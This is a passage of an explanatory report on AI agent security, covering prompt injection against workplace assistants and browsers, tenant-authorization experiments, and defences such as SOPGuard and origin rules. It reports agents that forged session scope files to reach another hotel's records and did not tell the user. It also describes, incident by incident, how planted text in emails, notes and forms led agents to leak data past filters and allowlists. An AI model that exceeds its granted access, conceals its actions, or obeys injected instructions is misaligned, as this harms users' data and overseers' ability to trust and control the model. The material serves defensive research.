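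Lists of forbidden commands did worst. One team collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them, then ran the proposed bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. Many different commands can usually achieve the same effect, so a list that bans only some of them is easy to evade.

Sandboxes restrict what a command can affect, regardless of how it is written, but they can fail too. In one experiment, capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses that researchers had deliberately introduced into containers. This doesn't show that models can escape from a well-configured container. Claude Code had two flaws, since patched, that could let a hostile project run code or steal access keys before the user had decided whether to trust the project. At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2026,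 contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under rules that required them to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the agent.

Meta's Muse gives each user's agent its own cloud computer, which is a stronger form of separation. But this protects only the data that users keep off that computer, and NebuSec's attack still reached the files and credentials stored on it.

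People also give up isolation when it gets in the way of their work. Researchers who reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access to their files and a stream of approval requests. They propose that the file system hold an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can inspect or undo them. This would let a user restore a deleted folder, but it couldn't undo the leak of a file the agent has already sent to someone else.

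## Agents that act for several accounts or tenants

The credential an agent uses determines what it can read from a cloud service, even if the agent runs in a sandbox on the user's computer. One credential may cover many customers' data. A hotel group, for example, may manage all its properties through one account. Most services rely on checking the credential, which doesn't confine the agent to the property its task concerns.

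### The usual tenant check

Suppose an online service stores reservations for many hotels, and each hotel is a tenant. To get a hotel's reservations, a program sends the user's credential and the hotel's number. The service returns the reservations only if the user is authorized for that hotel.

Baig and colleagues call this parameter-mediated authorization, because the caller chooses the tenant by setting a parameter in the request. The method relies on the assumption, rarely stated by developers, that the program's code determines which hotel goes in the request. In ordinary booking software, that is the hotel the user clicked on. To put a different hotel's number in the request, an attacker has to change the code or steal the credential.

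When an agent makes the request, the model writes the hotel's number, and any text in the context can influence what it writes. A guest could plant text in a booking's notes field that leads the agent to name a second hotel. If the user manages that hotel too, every step of the check succeeds and the service returns the second hotel's records. The attack requires neither a bug in the service nor the user's password.

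### How much one credential exposes

Let E(p) be the set of tenants that user p is entitled to, and Rows(t) the records of tenant t. According to Baig and colleagues, an attacker who controls the agent can reach the union of the records of all those tenants:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t ∈ E(p)

Suppose an operator manages 40 hotels, each with 1,000 records of its own, and asks an agent to summarize this week's reservations at one of them. The task requires at most 1,000 records. If the agent follows text planted by an attacker, it can reach all 40,000, including 39,000 that belong to the other 39 hotels. An agent working for an employee of a single hotel could reach only that hotel's 1,000 records. The attacker needs only one successful injection in either case, so the people with the widest access are the most rewarding targets.

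The formula covers what the agent can read, but stealing data also requires a way to get it out. If the agent shows its answer only to the operator, who is already allowed to see data from all 40 hotels, the attacker gains nothing. Data can leak when the agent can also write to a guest or prepares reports for staff who work at only one hotel.

### An experiment with hotel records

Baig and colleagues tested the problem with data from a commercial system for managing hotels. Each agent worked for a user who was entitled to three hotels, on a task that concerned one of them. The agents got one of three versions of the tools:

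- With a validated parameter, the agent named a hotel and the server checked that the user was entitled to it.
- Without a parameter, the tool had no setting for the hotel, and the server took the hotel from a record of the session.
- With a parameter and an instruction, the server made the usual check, and the agent's standing instructions also told it never to retrieve another hotel's data.

The experiment had 373 trials with eight model configurations, which reached the tools through either a command line or MCP. Some trials were harmless controls. In others, the user asked for a comparison with a second hotel, the user's message contained a fake system directive, or a guest's note contained planted instructions. The researchers used the server's log to determine whether the agent had received another hotel's records, because the agent's own account might be wrong.

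The table shows how often the agent obtained another hotel's records when the tool had a validated parameter.

| Model | User asks for a comparison | Fake system directive | Planted text in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
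| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In the comparison trials, 26 of 41 agents requested the second hotel's records, and the server supplied them every time. This is the paper's main result, but it is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because the user had asked for the comparison and was entitled to both hotels' records. Many managers would consider the answer correct. Baig and colleagues count it as a leak because the session was for one hotel. They chose an ordinary business request to show that the server can't distinguish a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one.

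The server also supplied the records all 46 times that an agent followed a fake directive or planted text. The nine cases that started with a guest's note most resemble a real attack, because an outsider could have written the note. All nine involved Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models never followed injected instructions in these trials, so switching models could greatly change a company's risk, even if its own code stayed the same.

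The standing instruction seemed to work. No agent that had it retrieved the second hotel's records in 33 comparison trials. Claude retrieved them in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. But the researchers tested the instruction only on Claude and GPT-5.6, so the results don't show whether it would have stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini. Even for the models they tested, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

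### Agents that changed their own access

When the tool had no parameter, no agent obtained another hotel's records by using it as designed. But in 12 of the 56 comparison trials with this version, the agent got the records by forging the session's scope, which specified the hotel the session covered, so that it named the second hotel. The agents could do this because the test system kept the scope in an unprotected file and let them run commands on the test machine. Eleven of the 12 agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4 mini. None told the user what it had done.

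The agents found the weakness while trying to do what the user wanted, and no attacker had asked for this. Seven edited the file they already had, and five wrote a new one. The researchers' first detector looked for a file in an unexpected place, so it found only five of the 12.

Baig and colleagues initially thought that command-line access explained the forgeries. They tested this by running Claude 15 times with access and 15 times without it, and Claude forged nothing in any of the runs. An agent must be able to change the file to forge it, but not every model with that ability will do so. A company can remove the ability, but it can't count on a model that doesn't forge files now to behave the same way after the next update.

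Some agents also used another trial's session file. The server logged these requests under the trial that owned the file, so one Claude agent appeared to have leaked records that a different agent had taken. The researchers excluded these cases from the 12 after comparing request times. Real companies' logs also often identify requesters by their credentials, so someone reading them would attribute such requests to the wrong person or program.

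### Moving the choice out of the agent's reach

Baig and colleagues propose a remedy with three main parts. The tools have no tenant argument, so the agent can't name a tenant. The server takes the list of permitted tenants from a credential that the login service has signed, and an agent can't alter the list without invalidating the signature. The database then applies the list to every query, even if a programmer forgets to include the check in a new tool.

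The filter also has to cover every table that a query uses. In the hotel system, a booking at one hotel can refer to a guest record that another hotel created, because the hotels share a guest registry. This happened in 15.72% of the rows in one of the table relationships studied. A query could therefore return only the right hotel's bookings and still reveal names and telephone numbers from another hotel's records.

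The signature would have prevented the 12 forgeries. The deployed server refused all seven kinds of request that the researchers sent with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials. But a signature doesn't stop an agent from using someone else's valid credential that it finds on the same machine, as some agents did with session files. Developers also have to keep credentials out of the agent's reach.

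The remedy is of limited help to the operator of 40 hotels. Its formal goal is that the agent receives records only from tenants in E(p), the same set as in the reach formula, and the ordinary tenant check already achieves this. If the operator's signed credential lists all 40 hotels, the agent can still read records from all of them. When an agent needs to work on one hotel, the design lets it select that hotel from the permitted list, so the model again makes the choice. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal doesn't restrict the agent to the tenant intended for a session.

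In the experiment, the version without a parameter protected the other two hotels, except from forgery, because the session covered only one. The operator could get the same protection by choosing the hotel before the agent starts and giving it a credential for that hotel alone. An injected agent could then reach 1,000 records instead of 40,000. To compare all 40 hotels, though, the agent would again need access to all of them.

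### What the remedy costs

A database uses an index, much like the index of a book, to find a tenant's records quickly. If the credential supplies a list of permitted tenants, some obvious ways of checking a record against that list prevent the database from using the index properly. On one large table, such a check took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. Rewriting the check so that the database could look up each permitted tenant directly returned the same records in 101 milliseconds.

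This is the 57-fold latency ratio in the paper's summary. It compares two methods of enforcing the same rule, not the latency of a system before and after adding isolation. If the table has an index on the tenant, developers can avoid most of the delay by choosing the faster method. About a fifth of the tables the researchers examined didn't have one.

The hotel company's live system uses neither form, because its database lacks the necessary changes. Instead, one application module adds the filter to each query. This is less secure, since any code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's records. It is also slow for users with many hotels. A query took about 1.1 seconds for a user with 10 hotels but 10 seconds for one with 15, because the database switched to a worse search method. It was no faster with 30, so an operator of 40 hotels would probably wait at least as long. With enforcement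 in the database, a query took about 1.5 seconds for a user with 20 hotels.

At three hotels, the live system's query took 387 milliseconds longer than a plain tenant filter, and 346 of those came from excluding deleted records without a suitable index. Baig and colleagues expect a new index to fix this, but they couldn't test it because they had only a read-only copy of the database. Their design also opens a new database connection for each request so that one user's permissions can't carry over to another. This added 638 milliseconds, although the measurement was made over a private network link that other systems might not need.

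Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, which operates the hotel system, and they tested their own design. They report many results that count against it, including the forgeries and two performance claims they withdrew. The evidence comes from one company's database, and outsiders can't examine the production data. The version with enforcement in the database, which they consider stronger, ran only on a local copy with the same structure.

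### Misled agents and faulty code in public cases

A tenant can lose data because an agent follows planted text, because programmers made an ordinary mistake, or because both happened in the same attack. The table covers the best-documented public cases involving workplace tools and assistants.

| Case | Was an agent misled? | Was ordinary code faulty? | Where the data could go |
|---|---|---|---|
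| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Yes | No | From a user's private repositories to their public one |
| Asana MCP server, June 2025 | No | Yes | From one customer to another |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Yes | Yes, in safeguards on output | From one employee's mail and files to an outsider |
| SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | From one employee's mail and files to an outsider |
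| SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, in a safeguard on links | From one company's sales records to an outsider |
| ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, in a safeguard on outgoing traffic | From one employee's mail, chats and files to an outsider |

The Asana case is the only one in which the separation between two customers of the same service failed. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers connect chatbots to their projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one customer's data to another. It took the server offline the same day and notified customers on 16 June. Asana said that nobody had hacked its systems, and UpGuard (2025), a security company, found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another customer's data.

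The bug in Asana's MCP server could have exposed tasks, comments and uploaded files, though each user could reach only the kinds of data their own permissions covered. Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025). The exposure didn't depend on an agent following planted text, so a model that resisted every injection wouldn't have prevented it. A tenant filter in the database might have prevented it, but Asana offered its full analysis only on request, so it isn't clear whether a missing filter was the cause.

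Asana asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to another organization. That is hard when a chatbot made the requests, because the user may have read only the chatbot's summary without knowing which records went into it.

### Private and public repositories on GitHub

The GitHub case is the nearest public example of the reach formula, with repositories in place of tenants. A user had connected Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account contained several private repositories and a public one where anyone could open an issue. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an issue planted in the public repository led the agent to read the private ones.

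The user had only asked the agent to look at the open reports. The agent then copied private information into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included details of private projects, the user's plans to move abroad and their salary. This was a demonstration on a test account with Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time.

GitHub's permission check correctly allowed the access, because the user was entitled to read every repository involved. All the data came from one account, so the attack didn't cross between customers until the agent made it public. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by correcting its server's code, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that software outside the model can enforce. This rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also prevent legitimate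 work that involves two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules.

Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers say that users could prevent the attack by checking these requests carefully, but suspect that many choose "always allow".

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a scan for passwords, access keys and similar secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan protects data an attacker could use to break into other systems, but it wouldn't detect private details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad, because they don't look like access keys.

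### EchoLeak and other leaks from workplace assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's email and any company files the employee has permission to open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that the security company Aim Security demonstrated in January 2025. An outsider sent the employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Its answer caused the employee's app to automatically send a request containing confidential data to the attacker's server.

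The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of servers that the Copilot window could contact. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it forwarded the window's request to the attacker's server. The Teams service was a second confused deputy, and it contained no language model.

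Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and opened no other organization's files. Microsoft's separation between tenants therefore held, even though the data left the company. A tenant check controls who may ask for a record, and here a legitimate employee was asking. The failure came afterwards, when the answer disclosed the record to someone else.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

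EchoLeak was new because it needed no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral's broader claim, that it was the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete leak from an AI system in commercial use, seems too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, which Microsoft fixed that July. A malicious email led the product to collect data from the user's inbox, though the user had to click a link to complete the leak.

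In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak, SearchLeak, in Copilot's company-wide search. *Une vulnérabilité critique de Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that it combined prompt injection with flaws in ordinary web code and could take login codes, emails and calendar details after one click. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, were also at risk. In August, Varonis published CoSnitch, which used malicious web addresses and planted false information in Copilot's lasting memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too.

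SalesBleed shows how an outsider's text can enter a company's records. Many companies have a web form for potential customers, and Salesforce's sales software can store each entry directly in the company's database. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity Labs planted instructions in such an entry. When the company's agent later processed the entry, it retrieved other customers' names and deal sizes and sent them out. These customers were the company's own clients, so all the records belonged to a single Salesforce tenant.

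Zenity Labs reported the problem in June, and by 18 August Salesforce had fixed the safeguard on links that let the data out. The fix blocked the route this attack used, but an agent that can still read strangers' form entries and search the whole customer database remains dangerous if someone finds another way to get data out. Zenity Labs noted that it could have used its planted text to request anything the agent's search tool could reach.

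Copilot's history suggests that people will probably find other ways to get data out of it. On 3 December 2026, a year and a half after EchoLeak became public, *ReLeak*, by Simonovich (2026) of the security company Cato Networks, described three more ways for an email to make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November and that the researchers knew of no real attacks. One control that failed was a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox.

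*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. A planted email made the agent search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

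## Measuring cross-origin leaks and applying origin rules to agents

Researchers who publish attacks on agents rarely report how often the attacks fail. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues released SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agentic browsers carry private data from one origin's page to another's. They also built SOPGuard, a defence that applies the same-origin policy to what an agent writes. Trail of Bits and Google have each proposed a different way to apply origin rules to agents.

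### How SOPBench works

Each test pairs a source page that contains private information with a destination page, from a different origin, where the agent can write. Wang and colleagues used ten kinds of source page: shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment portals, document storage, health insurance and pharmacies. The destinations imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which makes 50 pairings. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, so the tests didn't expose real people's data or post anything on live websites.

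A run with an attacker has four steps:

1. The user asks the agent to do an ordinary task on the source page that involves private data.
2. The user moves to the destination page and asks for another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment.
3. The agent reads text that the attacker has planted there, perhaps in the comment itself, to make it write the private data into the page.
4. The researchers compare what the agent wrote with the data the attacker wanted. They count a leak only if the two match exactly.

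The agent already has the private data in its context when it reads the planted text, so it doesn't need to open another site. In Brave's attack on Comet, by contrast, the agent had to fetch a login code from Gmail.

The attacker controlled the whole page on Google Forms, but only a post or comment on the other sites. Wang and colleagues wrote some of the planted text by hand. They also optimized some of it automatically, using one language model to rewrite the text and another to score each version by how well it worked in a complete run.

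They tested three open-source agents (BrowserOS and two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct) 100 times on each pairing. They had to run Comet and Atlas by hand, so they tested those browsers three times per pairing, using only the handwritten text.

The leak rates are probably too low because the exact-match rule ignores partial or reworded leaks. But the attacker also had an unusual advantage, because they always planted text requesting the data the agent had just handled, and a real attacker usually wouldn't know what that was. A real attacker could instead ask for anything private in the conversation, but SOPBench doesn't measure how well that would work.

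### How often the browsers leaked

The table shows how often BrowserOS, using GPT-5.4, leaked data from a bank page.

| Destination | Handwritten text | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% |
| GitHub | 78% | 88% |
| X | 70% | 73% |
| Discord | 41% | 50% |
| Reddit | 27% | 65% |

With handwritten text, the rate for this browser and model across all 50 pairings was lowest from a recruitment portal to Reddit (3%) and highest from nine of the ten sources to Google Forms (100%). Optimized text raised the lowest rate to 49%. A low rate may therefore show only that the attacker put little effort into the text.

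Google Forms may have done so badly because forms normally ask for information, so a request for private data doesn't look out of place. The attacker's control of the whole page may also have contributed. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations.

Three runs are too few to reliably estimate how often a single pairing leaks, because an agent that leaks half the time will leak in all three about one time in eight. The totals are more informative, with 150 runs each. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked in 99, Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92, and Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 100.

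The older research systems generally leaked more. With GPT-5.4 mini, SeeAct exceeded 80% on 32 of the 50 pairings and BrowserOS on 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer products have stronger safeguards. BrowserOS's standing instructions, for example, warn the agent about prompt injection, which may help but did not prevent the high rates on those 21 pairings.

The results don't seem to be due to the test pages being artificial. In a smaller test on saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 40% to 98% of runs, depending on the pairing.

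### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested whether BrowserOS would leak data when nobody had planted anything. They embedded a source page in a destination page as an iframe. The user asked the agent to write something like a summary of the whole page into a text box on that page. The agent included data from the embedded page in every test (a leak rate of 1.00), across all three models and all nine pairings.

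When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no planted text, the researchers saw no leaks. Having private data in its history wasn't enough to make the agent write it somewhere else.

The rate of 1.00 is less serious than it sounds. The user asked for a summary of everything on the page, and the agent provided one. The same-origin policy would stop a script from doing this, but a person could do it by copying the text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that embedded pages seldom contain secrets on the modern web. Still, the result shows that an agent can break the same-origin policy while doing exactly what its user asked, and training against prompt injection would not prevent that.

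### Trying to detect the planted text

A browser could scan each page for planted instructions and keep the agent away from suspicious pages. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 pages with planted text and 100 clean pages for each of the five destination sites. WebSentinel, BrowseSafe and WARD are designed for web agents, while PromptArmor and DataSentinel are more general. The ranges below show how results varied across the five sites.

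| Detector | Planted text it missed | Clean pages it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

WebSentinel did best on GitHub pages, where it missed nothing and flagged 6% of clean pages. Even that could be too many false alarms. If one page in 1,000 contained planted text, the detector would flag about 60 clean pages for each malicious one. On Google Forms, where it flagged 44% of clean pages, it would flag about 440 for each malicious one.

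A detector can still be useful as one layer among several. BrowseSafe, for instance, combines its detector with changes to the agent's architecture, which this test didn't cover. But in the iframe test, the data moved without any planted text, so a detector would have nothing to find.

### Trail of Bits' rules for a mixed context

Origin rules don't require anyone to recognize hostile text. In January 2026, Trail of Bits proposed a simple set that extends the same-origin policy. The software around the model lists every origin whose content has entered the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin, and checks the list before the agent makes a request.

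| Origins in the context | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

The last rule is strict because nobody can tell which origins influenced the model's output once the context contains content from several of them. Trail of Bits treats a web search as content from several origins, since the results come from many sites and the search terms can leak data. The agent may therefore search only while the list is empty.

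Suppose a user wants an agent to copy a retailer's prices into a notes site. The list starts empty, so the agent can open the retailer's page. That adds the retailer to the list, so the software blocks the request to the notes site. Opening the notes site first doesn't help, because the agent then can't reach the retailer. If the user attaches both pages to the chat, the agent can read both but can't save anything.

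The agent can still display the prices in the chat, and the user can paste them into the notes site, but the user wanted an agent so they wouldn't have to do that. Finding the cheapest retailer is even harder, because the agent can't open any of the results after a search.

Tasks on a single site fare better, but some would still fail. For example, if a shop serves its catalogue and checkout from different host names, the two are different origins, and the agent couldn't move between them.

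These restrictions would stop the cross-site leaks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, however persuasive the planted text was. An agent that had read a malicious page couldn't then open the user's mail. They would only partly stop the attack on Instagram, where the planted message and the private ones shared an origin. The agent couldn't send anything to the attacker's server, but if it had a tool for writing messages, it could send the data to the attacker within Instagram.

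Trail of Bits lists the rules among long-term solutions that need more research, and does not report testing them. The rules seem best suited to an agent that works on one site at a time. They would effectively prevent an agent from booking a trip across several airlines and hotels.

### Google's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design decides which origins to allow by looking at the user's task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a gating function, which checks each origin the agent proposes to use and decides whether the task needs it. Chrome then keeps two sets of origins for each session:

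- **Read-only origins** are those whose content the model may see. If a frame's origin isn't in either set, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it gives the model.
- **Read-writable origins** are those where the agent may also click and type.

For the price-copying task, the retailer would be read-only and the notes site read-writable, so the agent could read the prices and copy them into the notes. If the retailer's page contained planted instructions to open the user's mail, the gating function should block access, because copying prices doesn't require mail.

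The gating function doesn't receive web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also uses an ordinary program to check the URLs the model generates and allows only known, public ones, because an agent could leak data by putting it in a URL.

Deciding which origins a task needs is less clear-cut. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The Critic is a separate model built with Gemini, and its only input is a description of the proposed action. This protects it from planted text, but the Critic can still misjudge what a task needs.

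The sets also don't control which data moves between allowed origins. An agent allowed to read the retailer's site and write to the notes site could copy the user's order history along with the prices. If the notes site were public, this would leak the order history even though the sets allowed both the read and the write. If a user's task involved both email and Reddit, the sets alone wouldn't stop the kind of leak that SOPBench measures.

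It isn't clear how much of the design Chrome currently uses. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. This may explain why Gemini read Roesner and Kohlbrenner's cross-origin frames a few weeks later, since Chrome would have needed the read-only set to decide which frames to hide.

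In April, Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, wrote that the team was tuning its defences based on real use of auto browse, the feature that the sets are supposed to constrain, and had built more collections of attacks to test them. By October, Google had extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

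The latest official description is *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published on 4 August. Berschadski writes that Google is limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to its immediate task, but doesn't say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

Chromium's public source code contains switches for checking the agent's navigation to a new origin. One, which is off by default, makes Chrome confirm the navigation with either Google's server or the user. Chromium also has a trial mode in which the browser queries the server but only logs the response. Google can turn features on without changing the defaults in the source code, so these defaults don't establish which checks run for Chrome users.

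Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries. It hasn't published leak rates with and without the sets, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the sets add.

### How SOPGuard labels data

Trail of Bits' rules treat everything in the context as equally suspect once the context contains text from several origins. SOPGuard tries to identify which origins each piece of text came from, so that it interrupts the agent only when data is about to move from one origin to another. Wang and colleagues built it into BrowserOS.

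SOPGuard keeps a database alongside the agent's ordinary history. Each entry has the form (id, d, O, J), where id is an identifier, d is the data, O is the set of origins the data came from, and J lists any earlier entries it derives from. SOPGuard works in four steps.

1. **Label what the agent reads.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content with that page's origin. J is empty because the content comes directly from the page.
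2. **Infer what new text derives from.** After each response, SOPGuard asks the agent to identify any new data in it and the earlier entries behind that data. The new data gets all the origins of those entries: O = ⋃ Oⱼ, taken over every j ∈ J.
3. **Compare with the destination.** When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text in the database. If there is no match, it asks the agent to infer where the text came from. It then checks whether any of the text's origins differs from the page's origin.
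4. **Ask for approval on a mismatch.** SOPGuard stops the action and displays a pop-up that identifies the origins involved. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

Suppose the agent reads three prices on the retailer's site and calculates their average. The average doesn't appear on the page, but SOPGuard should label it with the retailer's origin because it derives from the prices. When the agent tries to type it into the notes site, the user gets a pop-up because the origins differ. If the agent then corrects the spelling of an old note, the text comes only from the notes site, so SOPGuard should let it through without asking the user.

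A simpler method would attach every origin in the history to everything the agent writes. This would catch every cross-origin transfer, but Wang and colleagues rejected it because it would cause too many false alarms, like a pop-up for the spelling correction. They also chose not to block all cross-origin transfers, since people have good reasons to make them, such as sending a shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord.

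SOPGuard would probably have interrupted some published attacks. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the agent changed the delivery address on an Amazon order because of a comment on X. The new address came from X, so typing it into Amazon should have triggered a pop-up. The attack on Instagram would not have triggered one if the agent had sent the stolen data within Instagram.

The check runs when the agent uses a tool to write text into a page. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar check for clicks or for the web addresses the agent opens. An agent that clicks a "share" button may move a private document without typing any of it. Trail of Bits leaked data through web addresses, so a complete defence would also need something like Chrome's address check.

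### How well SOPGuard worked

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS's violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00, both with an attacker and in the iframe test. But Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result means that SOPGuard stopped every attempted leak and asked the user about it. The rate doesn't measure how many leaks would remain once real users answered the pop-ups.

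Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard on four sets of ordinary tasks, five times each, and found no statistically significant difference in success. The largest drop in an average score was 0.8 percentage points. BrowserOS did poorly on some of these sets even without SOPGuard. With GPT-5.4, for example, it completed about a third of one set and less than a quarter of two others.

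SOPGuard increased running time by between 2.07% and 5.79%, usually a few seconds per task. It also makes extra calls to the language model, which cost money, but the paper doesn't report how much.

To test the labels, the researchers had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and produce a series of results from them. Human annotators recorded the correct origins for each result. The score was the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of origins in both the correct set and the agent's set divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. If the correct origins were the bank and the shop but the agent listed only the bank, the score would be 1/2.

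GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every setting, and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 with two, four and six origins. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. Attaching every origin in the history gave much lower scores throughout.

The average doesn't show how dangerous the mistakes were. An unnecessary label causes only a false alarm, but a missing one can let data leak. If text came from the bank and the shop but the agent listed only the shop, SOPGuard would still stop the text from going to Reddit, which is a different origin from the shop. But it would let the bank data go to the shop without a pop-up.

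### An agent that labels its own data

Ordinary code compares the origins, so planted text can't change how the comparison works. But the labels often come from the agent, which reads the attacker's text. Mellafe Zuvic's objection to letting a model set its own limits applies here too, since text that gets the agent to leak data might also get it to mislabel the data.

Wang and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. They planted text meant to make the agent leak the data and misidentify the destination page as its source. If this worked, the origins would match and no pop-up would appear.

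On 100 sampled cases, handwritten versions of this attack hardly raised the violation rate. Optimized versions raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. An attacker who targets the labels can therefore push the rate slightly above 0.00, although this attack was much less effective than the attacks on an unprotected browser.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the attack is hard. First, when the agent copies data exactly, SOPGuard may find it in the database and use the stored label without querying the agent. Second, when SOPGuard does have to query the agent, the planted text must fool the agent twice, and wording that achieves one goal may not achieve the other. An attacker could try to avoid a database match by having the agent reword the data, but the planted text would still have to fool the agent twice.

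SOPGuard's designers accept that someone may find a stronger attack, perhaps by corrupting the labels on intermediate results. They carried out the attacks in these tests themselves, and had less reason than a real attacker to keep trying. The defence could also work less well with weaker models, because it depends on the agent's ability to trace its own work.

Google avoids this weakness in its gating function by keeping web content out of it. SOPGuard can't easily do the same, because recognizing that a sentence summarizes a private email requires reading both, and language models do this best. A separate model could do the labelling, but it would still have to read text that an attacker might have written.

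### Whether people will read the approvals

Even perfect labels would leave the final decision to the user. Wang and colleagues argue that approval turns an automatic transfer into a manual one, like copying and pasting. But a user who presses "Approve" may not know what the agent is about to write, whereas a user who copies and pastes an account number has chosen both the number and where to put it.

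The pop-up, as Wang and colleagues describe it, identifies the two origins. In the price-copying task, the user expects a warning that data is moving from the retailer to the notes site. If planted text made the agent copy the order history as well, the warning would name the same two sites. Showing the exact text being copied would help, at least when it is short. Trail of Bits considers a similar idea, showing users the content that enters the chat, but doubts that people will read long documents carefully and warns that such reviews may become "security theater".

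If SOPGuard catches every attempted leak but the user approves a fraction *a* of the pop-ups without reading them, the share of runs that leak is the rate without SOPGuard multiplied by *a*. On Google Forms, BrowserOS leaked data in nearly every run without SOPGuard. With SOPGuard, a user who approved one pop-up in five without reading it would still leak data in about 20% of runs.

Nobody knows what the fraction would be for agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite three studies on ignored warnings and careless approvals, from 2007 to 2010. One examined browsers' phishing warnings, and another examined permission prompts in Windows. The studies are old, and the people in them were doing the work themselves. Someone who has handed a task to an agent may pay even less attention, or may take a rare interruption more seriously.

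SOPGuard's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how rarely it interrupts the user. Its accurate labels help partly by preventing pointless pop-ups. But people use agents largely for work across several sites, and each legitimate transfer between sites would still trigger a pop-up. A user who copies prices from ten shops into a notes site might approve ten harmless requests before seeing a harmful one. Wang and colleagues report no user study, so their results don't show whether that user would notice the harmful request.

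## Labelling each piece of data instead of each site

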